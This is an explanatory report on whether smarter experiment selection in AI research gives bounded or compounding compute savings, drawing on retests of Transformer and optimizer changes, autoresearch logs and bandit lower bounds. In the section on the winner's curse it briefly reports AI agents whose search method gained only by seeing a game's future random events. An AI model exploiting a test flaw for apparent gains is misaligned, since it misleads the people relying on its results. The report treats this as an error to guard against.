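# Whether smarter experiment selection yields bounded or compounding compute savings

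## What experiments cost in AI research, and three kinds of saving

Developers create AI systems such as language models through training runs, in which many specialized chips adjust a model's billions of numeric settings until it predicts text, writes code or solves problems well. The computing power this takes is called compute. A developer can get a better model by using more compute in the training run or by finding better methods, such as a different arrangement of the model's parts, a better rule for adjusting the settings, or cleaner data. Researchers can rarely tell from theory which new method will help, so they run experiments. Most of these experiments are themselves training runs, so they use compute too. Experiment selection means deciding which experiments to run, in what order, and when to stop them. A laboratory that selects well gets more improvement out of the same chips.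 The size of this gain is disputed, as is whether it has a limit or compounds.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' total spending on research and development compute with their spending on final training runs, the runs that produce released models. Final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent in 2024, 22.6% of $141 million at the Chinese company MiniMax, and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai, also Chinese. The rest paid for experiments, but also for synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. If experiments made up only a third of that remainder at OpenAI, halving spending on them would still have saved more than all of its final runs cost.

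### From small runs to large ones

AI labs test new ideas in small training runs before using them in expensive ones. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) sketches a typical month at a leading lab. Individual researchers debug their code in very small warm-up runs. Each team then makes about one small training run a week, the better ideas go on to larger tests, and the ones that keep working end up in the big run. Ted Moskovitz, who leads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, described a similar process in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*. He said that experiments that pass a cost-benefit test reach the people who decide on the big runs, who want to reduce their uncertainty before they commit the compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, notes that developers often call the experiments that prepare for a final run "derisking runs".

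The funnel has two parts that use very different amounts of compute. Screening is the low-compute testing that weeds out most ideas. Confirmation is the larger set of runs that establishes whether a promising idea works at the scale that matters, and the compute it takes is the confirmation cost. Laboratories cannot skip confirmation, because small runs mislead. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, who agreed that small experiments are standard practice but differed on how far they can replace large ones. One gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method may do nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2, OpenAI's early language models, but it works on their larger successors GPT-3 and GPT-4, so a laboratory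 that had screened it only on small models would have rejected it.

Nobody outside the companies knows how their experimental compute divides between screening and confirmation. The closest public evidence covers the compute used to develop individual successful methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, added up the arithmetic operations behind 36 methods used in two openly available models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the methods each required no more compute than training GPT-2. Among those that needed more than a negligible amount, the requirement grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett counted only experiments that appear in the original publications, which excludes failed attempts and, in many cases, confirmation at scale, so the totals may omit most of the compute used. The growth also doesn't prove that good ideas now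 take more compute to find, because researchers with more hardware also ran bigger experiments.

Compute limits how many ideas a laboratory can try. One researcher Forethought interviewed in March 2024 already described a backlog of experiments waiting to run. Since then, AI agents have taken over much of the coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and that running an experiment now takes almost no human time, though it still takes compute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still ranks compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. As coding takes less human time, more experiments wait for chips, and choosing which ones to run matters more.

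### Better choices, cheaper runs and more researchers

A laboratory's rate of progress is its experiment throughput (the number of useful experiments it can run per month, given its compute and labor) multiplied by the progress each experiment yields. Adding researchers or reducing the compute or labor each experiment needs raises throughput, while better selection raises the progress per experiment.

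Research taste is skill at choosing directions and experiments and at learning from results, and it is measured by progress per experiment. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecasting model that simulates the automation of AI research, uses the term in much the same way. Anthropic's description of taste and judgment includes choosing problems worth working on, sensing which findings are reliable, and knowing when to drop a line of work. A researcher with good taste also learns something from a failed run that improves the next choice, so taste covers more than picking the best options from a list.

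Adding researchers speeds up AI progress less than proportionally when the stock of chips stays the same. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, ten times the labor then yields about three and a half times the progress. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a present-day example in which engineers who work 1.6 times as fast speed up overall AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 or 1.2, because engineering is one part of the labor and labor is one input among several.

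Reducing the compute each run uses is a matter of technique. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a large supply of expert AI coders would speed up research by a factor of 1.2 to 2 by running smaller experiments where these suffice, and by a similar factor by reducing waste, for example by catching bugs before a run starts. They also count early stopping as a way to reduce waste. Stopping a hopeless run does save compute, but it requires a judgment about the idea being tested, so it belongs under experiment selection.

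Forethought asked its interviewees about these kinds of saving separately. It had five researchers imagine a company with 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, and guess how much various improvements would speed up the experimental part of a project. For better-designed experiments, two guessed between 10 and 15%, two guessed at least a doubling and at most a factor of four or five, and one gave no number. For smaller experiments, the guesses ranged from 5% to tenfold. These guesses cannot settle the question, since they come from only five people found through the interviewers' own contacts, but the reasons behind them are more interesting. One researcher thought that noise in experimental results limits how good anyone can get at selecting experiments. Another suspected that the value of experiments follows a power law, with a few worth far more than all the others,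 so a better selector could pick the most valuable ones more often.

### The cost of one insight

Simple accounting shows what is at issue between them. Call a finding an insight if it improves AI systems and survives confirmation. The hit rate, α, is the share of tested ideas that really work, and its value when researchers pick ideas without special skill is the base rate. Suppose that screening one idea costs *s* units of compute and that confirming one costs *c*. If a fraction α of ideas work, a laboratory has to screen 1/α of them on average to find one that does. It pays *s* each time, and then pays once for confirmation:

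cost per insight = *s*/α + *c*

Suppose 2% of ideas work, screening an idea takes 1 unit of compute, and confirming a success takes 50. A laboratory then screens 50 ideas on average for each success, so each success takes 50 units of screening and 50 of confirmation, or 100 in total. If better selection raises the hit rate tenfold, to 20%, screening falls to 5 units and the total to 55. Perfect selection, in which every idea works, still requires one screening and one confirmation, or 51 units. If confirmation took only 5 units, the same tenfold improvement would cut the total from 55 units to 10.

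| Hit rate | Cost per insight, confirmation at 50 units | Cost per insight, confirmation at 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (base rate) | 100 | 55 |
| 20% | 55 | 10 |
| 100% (perfect selection) | 51 | 6 |

When confirming a result takes a lot of compute, a tenfold better hit rate cuts the compute per insight by less than half, and a perfect hit rate saves little more. When confirmation takes little compute, the same improvement cuts the compute per insight by a factor of 5.5, and a perfect hit rate cuts it by a factor of about 9. In the first case, once the hit rate has reached 20%, confirmation uses 50 of the remaining 55 units. Halving the compute needed for confirmation would then save a laboratory 25 units, while choosing experiments better could save at most 4.

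The compute needed to confirm an idea varies widely. Nine of the 36 methods in Barnett's catalog needed almost no training compute, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and so cannot change what the model learns. A short test on enough chips is sufficient for such methods. A new rule for adjusting the model's settings could change what the model learns, so a short test may not be enough.

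Perfect selection uses *s* + *c* units of compute per insight, so the formula limits the saving to a factor of (*s*/α + *c*)/(*s* + *c*). This ratio equals 1/α when confirmation takes no compute, and it shrinks toward 1 as confirmation takes more. At a base rate of 2%, choosing ideas better can reduce the compute per insight by a factor of at most 50, and if confirmation takes 50 units, the limit is just under 2.

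The formula assumes that the screen rejects every useless idea, but real screens let some through. Suppose that 5% of useless ideas pass. At a 2% hit rate there are 49 useless ideas for each good one, so about two and a half of them go on to confirmation, and the compute needed per insight rises from 100 units to about 222. At a 20% hit rate it is 65. Raising the hit rate from 2% to 20% therefore saves a factor of 3.4 instead of 1.8, because better selection also avoids some compute-intensive confirmations of ideas that do not work. The maximum saving from selection is still 1/α. Even if the screen let everything through, each idea would take *s* + *c*, and perfect selection would save exactly that factor.

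A more serious gap in the accounting is that it treats all insights as equal. Suppose that two ideas in a hundred work, and that one improves a model by 1% and the other by 9%. Screening all hundred yields 0.1% per idea. A researcher who could pick out both good ideas would get 5% per idea, which is the expected factor of 50, but one who picked only the larger would get 9%, a factor of 90. The gain beyond 50 lasts only until the large insights run out and the researcher has to turn to smaller ones. But if the interviewee who suspected a power law is right, and new large insights keep turning up, then 1/α limits the number of insights per unit of screening but not the progress they bring.

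The ceiling also changes with the base rate, α. The 2% is illustrative, and actual hit rates depend on the field and on how strictly researchers test a claimed gain. If the easy ideas are found first and good ones become rarer, α falls. At a base rate of 0.2%, with confirmation taking 50 units, an unskilled laboratory uses 550 units per insight, while perfect selection still uses 51. The possible saving grows from a factor of 2 to nearly 11, and the ceiling rises from 50 to 500, even though no one has become more skilled at selecting experiments.

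### Bounded, growing and compounding savings

Let *k* be the factor by which better selection reduces the number of experiments per insight, compared with picking at the base rate.

A saving is bounded if *k* cannot exceed some fixed number, whatever the laboratory does. For example, the saving is bounded if the base rate stays at 2% and all insights are of equal size, because *k* cannot exceed 50. A team with a hit rate of 20% has then gained a factor of 10 and can gain at most another factor of 5.

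A saving is growing if *k* rises with the size or difficulty of the search but not as a result of earlier savings. Suppose that one of 64 recent changes to a program has broken a training run. Testing the changes one at a time takes about 32 runs on average. Switching off half of them, checking whether the fault persists, and repeating this on the half that contains the fault takes 6 runs, so the saving is about fivefold. With 1,024 changes, the figures are about 512 and 10, and the saving is about fiftyfold. The method is the same in both cases, and the saving is larger in the second only because there are more changes to search.

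A saving compounds if it speeds up progress, the progress further improves experiment selection, and selection improves fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. For example, suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months. Software efficiency is how much AI capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, relative to some starting date. Each doubling uses up easy ideas, so the next would need 1.5 times as many experiments if selection stayed the same. But better AI also selects better experiments. If each doubling of efficiency doubles the progress per experiment, the next one takes 12 × 1.5/2 = 9 months, then under 7, then about 5, so the saving compounds. If each doubling raises progress per experiment by only a quarter, the saving doesn't compound even though progress still improves selection, and the doublings take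 12 months, then more than 14, then more than 17.

Even a compounding saving must eventually end. If all of the improvement in the example came from a higher hit rate, that rate would rise by a third with each doubling of efficiency, because skill doubles while the base rate falls by a factor of 1.5. Starting at 2%, the hit rate would reach 100% after about 14 doublings, but by then efficiency would have risen more than ten-thousandfold.

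The difference matters most to forecasts of software-only acceleration, meaning faster AI progress from better algorithms and data with a fixed stock of chips. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* addresses the standard objection to such forecasts, which is that if research needs both labor and compute and neither can readily replace the other, automated researchers speed up progress only until compute runs short. Better experiment selection is one way around the shortage, and how much it helps depends on the kind of saving. The table below keeps the assumptions of the last example, with a fixed number of experiments per month and each doubling 1.5 times as hard as the one before. The bounded saving is a one-time factor of 10, the growing saving exactly offsets the rising difficulty, and the compounding saving doubles progress per experiment with each doubling.

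| Saving from selection | Time for the first six doublings | Time for the seventh |
|---|---|---|
| None | 249 months | 137 months |
| Bounded | 25 months | 14 months |
| Growing | 72 months | 12 months |
| Compounding | 39 months | 2 months |

A bounded saving can thus be very large, and for the first two years or so it looks the most dramatic of the three. A forecaster who saw only those years could easily mistake it for the start of a runaway process. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* uses the term "taste-only singularity" for the case in which doublings keep getting faster through better research taste alone, with no extra compute or better coding. Whether this happens in the model depends on how quickly taste improves compared with how quickly ideas become harder to find. The simulations range from a takeoff within months to an acceleration that fades until more compute is available.

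## How few machine-learning ideas work, and why claimed gains vanish

The examples above assumed that 2% of ideas work. Evidence on the real figure comes from two sources. Researchers sometimes retest published improvements side by side under the same conditions, and since early 2026 people who let AI agents run experiments unattended have published logs that include the failures. Neither source gives the exact figure, because published ideas have already passed their inventors' own tests and many of the ideas counted in the logs are small adjustments.

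### Retests of published ideas

Researchers have proposed many changes to the Transformer, the model architecture behind nearly all current language models. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 of them in one codebase at Google. They trained each variant on the same text for the same number of steps, mostly with about 223 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and tested it on three language tasks and English-to-German translation. Most changes brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mainly minor changes, changes that added parameters or slowed the model down, and changes that their inventors had developed in that same codebase.

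To check that they had implemented the other methods correctly, the team wrote to the inventors of 12 of them, and the six who replied all confirmed that the code was correct. A more serious objection is that every variant used the same training recipe, which may have suited the original design best. The team examined this for only one of the dozens of methods, the Universal Transformer, by trying 25 configurations. The best reduced its loss (a measure of prediction error) from 2.40 to 2.265, which was still worse than the unmodified Transformer's 2.182.

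Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the 2021 retest at Tencent with 19 changes, most of them newer, in models with 1.2 billion parameters. They compared average accuracy on 12 tests. Six changes scored clearly above the unmodified baseline, six clearly below it, and seven made no detectable difference. When the team used a stricter statistical threshold to account for the 19 comparisons, two of the improvements still passed. One of these then broke down during training at 3 billion parameters, in all three attempts. Only one change in 19, or about 5%, therefore succeeded. By Zhao and colleagues' count, the 2021 retest had found about five successes among more than 40 changes.

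A more lenient reading of the same data gives a much higher figure of 7 in 19, or 37%. It counts all seven promising changes that trained successfully at 3 billion parameters. All seven beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points, including two that had shown no clear gain at 1.2 billion. The seven comparisons share a single baseline run, so an unusually poor run would inflate all seven gains, though the gains are more than four times the run-to-run variation at 1.2 billion. The best performer at 1.2 billion came sixth of the seven at 3 billion, so the small runs separated good changes from bad ones but could not rank the good ones.

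A few of the ideas that held up matter a great deal. SwiGLU and RMSNorm, two changes that helped in the 2021 retest, have since become standard, and the 2026 baseline includes both. Each new idea has to improve on a model that already contains the earlier successes, which is one reason to expect a smaller share of ideas to work over time.

### Unequal tuning

When inventors measure gains from an idea that doesn't help, it is often because they tuned the new method more carefully than the old one. Before a training run starts, researchers choose its hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. Good choices can save a lot of compute, so a researcher who tunes a new method but copies the old method's hyperparameters from an earlier paper is partly measuring the effect of the tuning.

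In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) used the same automatic tuner on the LSTM, a language-model design from 1997, and on two newer designs with better published results. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model's prediction is split between, so lower is better. On a standard set of news text, the tuned LSTM reached 58.3. The same tuning improved the newer designs from their best published figures of 65.4 and 62.4 to 62.2 and 59.7, which was still worse than the LSTM. The tuning also used compute, with about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs.

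The same thing happened with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images by training two networks against each other. In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues tried 100 hyperparameter combinations for each of seven types of GAN on each of four data sets, then retrained the best ones 50 times. No type consistently beat one of the original versions, and a worse type could outscore a better one if it was given a larger tuning budget. Repeating the study would take a single chip of that era almost seven years.

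The clearest recent case concerns optimizers, the rules that adjust a model's parameters during training. AdamW has long been the standard, and inventors of rivals have commonly claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten rivals, tuning each optimizer's hyperparameters one at a time until no change helped further. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast, as large a gain as most of the rivals' inventors had claimed. No rival trained models more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The claim closest to the measured result was 1.4 times, for Soap, whose inventors were among the few to tune their baseline separately.

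The speedup also shrank as models grew. For the best rivals, including Soap and Muon, it fell from 1.3 or 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Wen and colleagues extrapolated that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

Later work casts doubt on that trend. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that Muon and Soap keep a speedup of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters if researchers rescale the hyperparameters correctly as the model grows. With a less suitable rule, Muon's speedup at the largest size drops below 1.1 times, so poor tuning can evidently hide a real gain as well as produce a false one. The sequel to the original retest, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), again finds a gain of about 10% for ordinary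 Muon, but 20 to 30% for a modified version, which also beat AdamW at 8 billion parameters. The experimenters chose the hyperparameters for the 8-billion-parameter comparison by hand, so the tuning may again have been unequal. Muon's gain looks real, but well short of a twofold speedup.

### Tests that are too short or too small

Some gains vanish because they exist only early in training. *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) tested six methods for training language models more efficiently, with budgets of 6, 12 and 24 hours. At 24 hours, none of the six improved performance on practical tasks. One method, layer stacking, starts with a shallow model and copies its layers to make a deeper one. On one of the two models tested, it scored 38.9 after 6 hours, against 34.2 for the baseline. After 24 hours it still scored 38.9, while the baseline had reached 39.5.

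Kaddour and colleagues also found a misleading comparison in several of the original papers. Researchers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a training run, and a model reaches its best performance only when the rate has fully decayed. If the new method finishes its schedule while the baseline is still partway through its own, comparing the two at that point makes the new method look faster than it is.

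Small tests can also miss real gains. Canon layers are a small addition to the Transformer that lets neighboring words share information. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that in earlier academic-scale tests, the layers' benefit was generally smaller than the variation between identical runs. When trained on at least ten times as much text, of better quality, Transformers with Canon layers outperformed those without them in every matched comparison.

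### Seed noise and the winner's curse

Two runs of the same program give different results because each starts from random parameter values and sees the data in random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so researchers call the resulting variation seed noise. Melis and colleagues measured it at 0.4 to 0.5 points of perplexity and treated only gaps of about 1.0 or more as reliable. Zhao and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points of accuracy and regarded any gain below about half a point as noise.

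Testing many ideas makes the problem worse. If each useless idea has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 19 passes is 1 − 0.95^19, or 62%. The top-scoring idea has probably also been lucky, so its score overstates its real benefit, which statisticians call the winner's curse. If a researcher tests 100 changes that do nothing, and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the best will appear to gain about half a point on average. Four of the six apparent improvements in the Tencent retest were roughly that size.

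A strict threshold protects against this but rejects some real gains. One of those four, QK-Norm, failed the strict test but held up across three training seeds and came second at 3 billion parameters.

Researchers can measure the winner's curse by rerunning the winner with new seeds. When Melis and colleagues retrained their tuner's best models this way, the average result was about one standard deviation worse than the original. In *Build, Don't Play* (2026), AI agents developed a program that plays the card game Hearthstone Battlegrounds and selected the best of many versions. The selected version appeared to gain 1.2 to 2.1 points on the seeds used for selection, but lost 0.7 points on new ones.

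Picking the highest-scoring method also favors methods that benefit from mistakes in the test. The same agents found a search method that seemed to raise the rate of first-place finishes by 23.6 points, but the method could see the game's future random events, and the gain disappeared once they fixed this. Some newer automated systems guard against such errors. The agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), for instance, measures how much scores vary between random seeds before it credits any improvement, then reruns its best result with other seeds. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) recommends checking every discovery on data that the search has never used. Both precautions add to the work of confirming a gain.

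### Counts of ideas tried and kept

Search logs come closer to the raw hit rate than retests do, because retests start from ideas that somebody thought worth publishing. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a tool that has an AI agent edit the training code of a small language model, run five-minute experiments and keep the changes that help. According to AI Productivity's *Karpathy's Autoresearch Bot Found 20 Real ML Improvements in 2 Days*, the agent tried about 700 changes, and about 20 of them, or 3%, held up. Adlrocha's *Auto-research* notes that together these cut the time to train a model to GPT-2's level from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

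| Search | Changes tried | Improvements kept | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, autoresearch | about 700 | about 20 | 3% |
| Karpathy, larger version (Garry's List) | 276 | 29 | 11% |
| Team of agents (*AutoScientists*, 2026) | 75 | 7 | 9% |
| One user with a smaller chip (The New Guard) | 33 | 7 | 21% |

The last figure is high partly because that user had just resized the model for a weaker chip, so simple adjustments to the learning rate and the model's width still helped. Many changes in the other logs are similar adjustments, and some critics told Fortune (2026) that autoresearch mostly rediscovers existing automated tuning methods.

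*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a typical rule, under which the agent keeps a change if its result beats the best so far and otherwise reverts it. Some useless changes pass this test by luck. Suppose a loop keeps 80% of the real improvements it tries and 5% of the useless changes. If it keeps 10.5% of everything, as in Karpathy's larger run, then about 7% of its ideas work. If it keeps 10% of the useless changes instead of 5%, the same overall rate means that fewer than 1% work. Without a measured false-positive rate, the share of changes kept gives little more than an upper limit on the share that work.

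Speed-run contests require stronger evidence. In *modded-nanogpt*, contestants race to train a small GPT-2 model to a fixed loss on eight chips, and must supply enough repeated runs that luck would produce the result less than 1% of the time. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the time fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 2 minutes 20 seconds in the second half of 2025. It was down to 81.2 seconds by May 2026, when djdumpling (2026) described a new record in *modded nanoGPT WR*. This 33-fold improvement in about two years shows that progress can be fast even when few ideas work, if tests take little compute and gains add up.

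However, the latest gains take a lot of searching. djdumpling's team went through dozens of failed experiments to save 0.6 seconds. In a related contest that counts training steps, agents run by the company Prime Intellect used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 chip-hours to lower the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. Many of those runs varied the same few ideas, so we can't use them to estimate what fraction of ideas work, but they show how much compute a 2% gain can take in a program that people have already optimized heavily.

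Low hit rates are also common outside AI research. Internet companies evaluate product changes with A/B tests, which show two versions to randomly chosen users. Kohavi (2022) lists success rates of 33% at Microsoft, 15% at its search engine Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% at Airbnb Search. The Microsoft figure comes from a study, reported by Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016), in which a third of ideas helped, a third made no difference and a third did harm. The teams had built all of these features believing them to be useful.

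### How many positive results are true

The hit rate also determines how far anyone can trust a positive result. A test's power is the chance that a real improvement passes it, and its false-positive rate is the chance that a useless idea passes. Take 1,000 ideas with a hit rate of 2%, 80% power and a false-positive rate of 5%. Twenty ideas really work, and 16 of them pass. Of the 980 useless ideas, 49 pass. So 65 ideas look successful, and only 16 of them, about 25%, are real. With *p* for power and *f* for the false-positive rate, the general formula is:

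share of positive results that are true = α*p* / (α*p* + (1 − α)*f*)

| Hit rate | True share, 5% false positives | True share, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 62% |
| 5% | 46% | 81% |
| 10% | 64% | 90% |
| 33% | 89% | 98% |

Kohavi reports that 22% of apparent wins in A/B tests are false when the success rate is 10%, which is what the formula gives for 80% power and a false-positive rate of 2.5%.

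If the 65 successful ideas were run again with new seeds, about 13 of the real ones and two or three of the useless ones would pass a second time, so about 84% of the ideas that passed twice would be real. But repetition only filters out ideas that passed by luck. If a badly tuned baseline makes 30% of useless ideas look good, 294 of them pass along with the 16 real ones, and only 5% of the passing ideas are real. Most of the 294 would pass again, because the second run uses the same weak baseline.

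### What a low hit rate means for selection

If 3 to 10% of the ideas in a search work, a perfect selector would need 10 to 33 times fewer screening runs to find the same number of insights. This is the 1/α ceiling, where α is the fraction of ideas that work. The agents and engineers behind these figures already used some judgment in choosing ideas, so the saving compared with choosing at random would be larger.

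It also means that confirmation takes more compute than screening. If screening an idea takes 1 unit and confirming it takes 50, as before, then screening the 1,000 ideas takes 1,000 units and confirming the 65 apparent successes takes 3,250, mostly for ideas that do not work. Better selection would avoid many of those confirmations.

Better selection cannot reduce the number of runs needed to confirm a small gain, though. Detecting a gain as large as the standard deviation of the noise, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, takes about 12 runs with the change and 12 without. A gain half that size takes about 50 of each, because the required number of runs grows with the inverse square of the gain. Zhao and colleagues did not have the budget for even the eight extra runs needed to test four of their apparent improvements with three seeds each.

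Selection also depends on priors, and researchers get many of theirs from published results. If researchers publish the 65 apparent successes but not the 935 failures, readers see three false successes for every real one. The literature is still useful, because a published idea has a 25% chance of working instead of 2%. But readers also learn from the false successes which kinds of idea look good against a weak baseline or in a short run, and AI models trained to predict experimental results can learn this too. A lab that records its failures and tests every idea against the same well-tuned baseline has a better source of priors than the published literature.

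## Bandit lower bounds: how many trials no method can avoid

Confirming one small gain takes many repeated runs, however well a laboratory chose the idea being tested. Mathematicians have proved similar minimums, called lower bounds, for whole searches, in which a researcher starts with many ideas and decides after each result what to run next. A lower bound means that no method can succeed with fewer than a stated number of experiments. If these bounds applied directly to AI research, they would firmly limit how much compute better experiment selection could save.

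### Choosing among ideas with noisy results

The usual model is the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines, called arms, with unknown average payouts. Each pull of an arm gives one random payout. In research, an arm is an idea, a pull is a training run, and the payout is the measured gain, which is the idea's true gain plus noise. The gambler wants to win as much as possible along the way, but a researcher usually just wants to know which idea is best, a problem called best-arm identification.

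An idea's gap, Δ, is the amount by which its true gain falls short of the best idea's, measured in noise units. One noise unit is the standard deviation between identical runs. Let δ be the chance of a wrong answer that the researcher will accept. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved in 2004 that any method that keeps to this error rate, whatever the true gains happen to be, needs on average at least this many runs, up to a constant factor:

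(sum of 1/Δ² over all ideas except the best) × ln(1/δ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a researcher has 100 ideas, the best beats each of the others by half a noise unit, and the researcher accepts a 5% chance of picking the wrong one. With the run-to-run variation of 0.2 percentage points that Zhao and colleagues measured, half a noise unit is a gain of 0.1 points. Each of the 99 weaker ideas adds 1/0.5² = 4 to the sum, and ln(1/0.05) is about 3, so the search takes about 1,200 runs.

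Later work supplied the constants. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) proves a formula that gives a minimum of about 1,700 runs for this example. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) proves a sharper one that gives about 2,500. It also introduces a strategy, Track-and-Stop, whose average number of runs approaches that minimum as the acceptable error shrinks, so there is little room left to prove a higher minimum or find a method that needs fewer runs.

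### Why the minimum exists

The argument depends on how hard it is to tell the real world from an imagined one that differs only in that one of the 99 weaker ideas is slightly better than all the others. A reliable method must name the original best idea at least 95% of the time in the real world and at most 5% of the time in the imagined one. Only runs of the altered idea can distinguish the two worlds, because every other idea behaves identically in both.

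Each run of that idea provides, on average, an amount of evidence equal to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how distinguishable two sources of results are. When the noise follows a bell curve, KL is Δ²/2, or 0.125 for a gap of half a noise unit. Kaufmann and colleagues show that the evidence must add up to at least ln(1/(2.4δ)), which is about 2.1 at 5% error, so the idea needs at least 17 runs. The same reasoning applies to each of the 100 ideas (for the best one, the imagined change makes it slightly worse than its rivals). Each run counts toward only one idea, so the total is at least 100 × 17 = 1,700 runs.

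### Adaptive and equal allocation

An adaptive method tries each idea a few times, drops those clearly behind and concentrates on the rest. In the example above, this saves little compared with running every idea equally often, because all the weaker ideas are equally hard to rule out.

An adaptive method saves much more when the gaps vary. Suppose one rival is a tenth of a noise unit behind the best idea and the other 98 are a full unit behind. Leaving out constants again, an adaptive method needs about 300 runs to rule out the close rival and 300 for all the others together. Equal allocation gives all 100 ideas the 300 runs that only the close rival requires, for a total of 30,000.

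*On Finding the Largest Mean Among Many* (Jamieson, Malloy and colleagues, 2013) shows how this advantage grows with the number of ideas, *n*. If all the gaps are large, equal allocation needs only about ln *n* times as many runs as an adaptive method. If the gaps narrow gradually toward the top, it can need on the order of *n*^1.98 runs, while an adaptive method needs on the order of *n*. For the set of gaps behind that result, the saving is about 19-fold with 100 ideas and 125-fold with 1,000. The saving can grow in a similar way when tuning training settings. In one case in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015), a method that repeatedly discards the worse half of the candidates needs a budget proportional to 4*n* log₂ *n*, against *n*² for equal allocation. With 1,024 candidates, equal allocation needs 26 times the budget.

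This saving grows, but only relative to equal allocation. AI labs already drop weak ideas after small runs, so any further saving for them depends on how much an already adaptive method could still improve.

### The gap entropy result

Two proofs from September 2026 largely answer that question for the bandit model. The sum of 1/Δ² leaves out one cost, which is that a researcher doesn't know in advance how large the gaps are and needs runs to find out. Chen and Li (2016), in *Open Problem*, conjectured how much this adds. They sorted the weaker ideas into groups by gap, with each group covering a factor of two, and computed the share *p* of the total sum that each group contributes. The gap entropy is the sum of *p* × ln(1/*p*) over the groups. It is zero if all the gaps are of similar size, and ln *d* if *d* groups contribute equally. Chen and Li conjectured that the minimum number of runs,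 up to a constant factor, is:

(sum of 1/Δ²) × (ln(1/δ) + gap entropy)

The entropy comes from how a method divides its allowance for error. A method that eliminates ideas group by group risks, at each stage, discarding the best one. Stricter tests reduce this risk but take more runs, so the method should allot more of the risk to the groups that take the most runs to test. The best division gives each group a share of δ equal to its share *p* of the sum, which gives the total number of runs in the formula.

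In *A Positive Resolution of the Gap-Entropy Conjecture*, Aronow, Kallus and Lopatto (2026) proved that no method can do better. They used large language models to suggest some of the arguments. Yao, Zhao and Zhou (2026) proved the same result concurrently in *Gap Entropy and Almost Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification* and verified their main theorems in the proof checker Lean. Both teams also constructed a single method that comes within a constant factor of the minimum for every set of ideas, apart from an extra term for the closest rival.

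The entropy adds little to the required number of runs. With about 350,000 ideas in ten groups of equal weight, it is ln 10, or about 2.3, which raises the number of runs by about three quarters at 5% error. So for unrelated ideas, cleverer allocation can improve on the best known methods only by a constant factor. That factor may still matter in practice, because Yao and colleagues describe the constants in their upper bounds as large.

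### Rare good ideas in an unlimited supply

Researchers can often think of almost endless ideas, of which a few work, and they want to find one that does. They seldom need the single best idea on a fixed list. Mathematicians study the search for one working idea as the most biased coin problem. A bag holds an unlimited number of coins, and a fraction α of them are heavy, meaning they land heads more often than the rest. A player has to find a heavy coin in as few flips as possible.

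Malloy, Tang and Nowak (2012), in *The Sample Complexity of Search over Multiple Populations*, proved a lower bound on the average number of trials, both for coins and for more general kinds of noisy result. The average is at least on the order of 1/α or 1/(α × KL), whichever is larger. As in the earlier formula, 1/α is the average number of draws per success. Dividing by KL accounts for the repeated flips needed to dismiss each light coin when the two kinds are hard to tell apart. If 2% of ideas work and a good idea beats a bad one by half a noise unit, 1/(α × KL) is 400 runs. With the theorem's explicit constants, the average is at least 340 runs at an error rate just under 5%.

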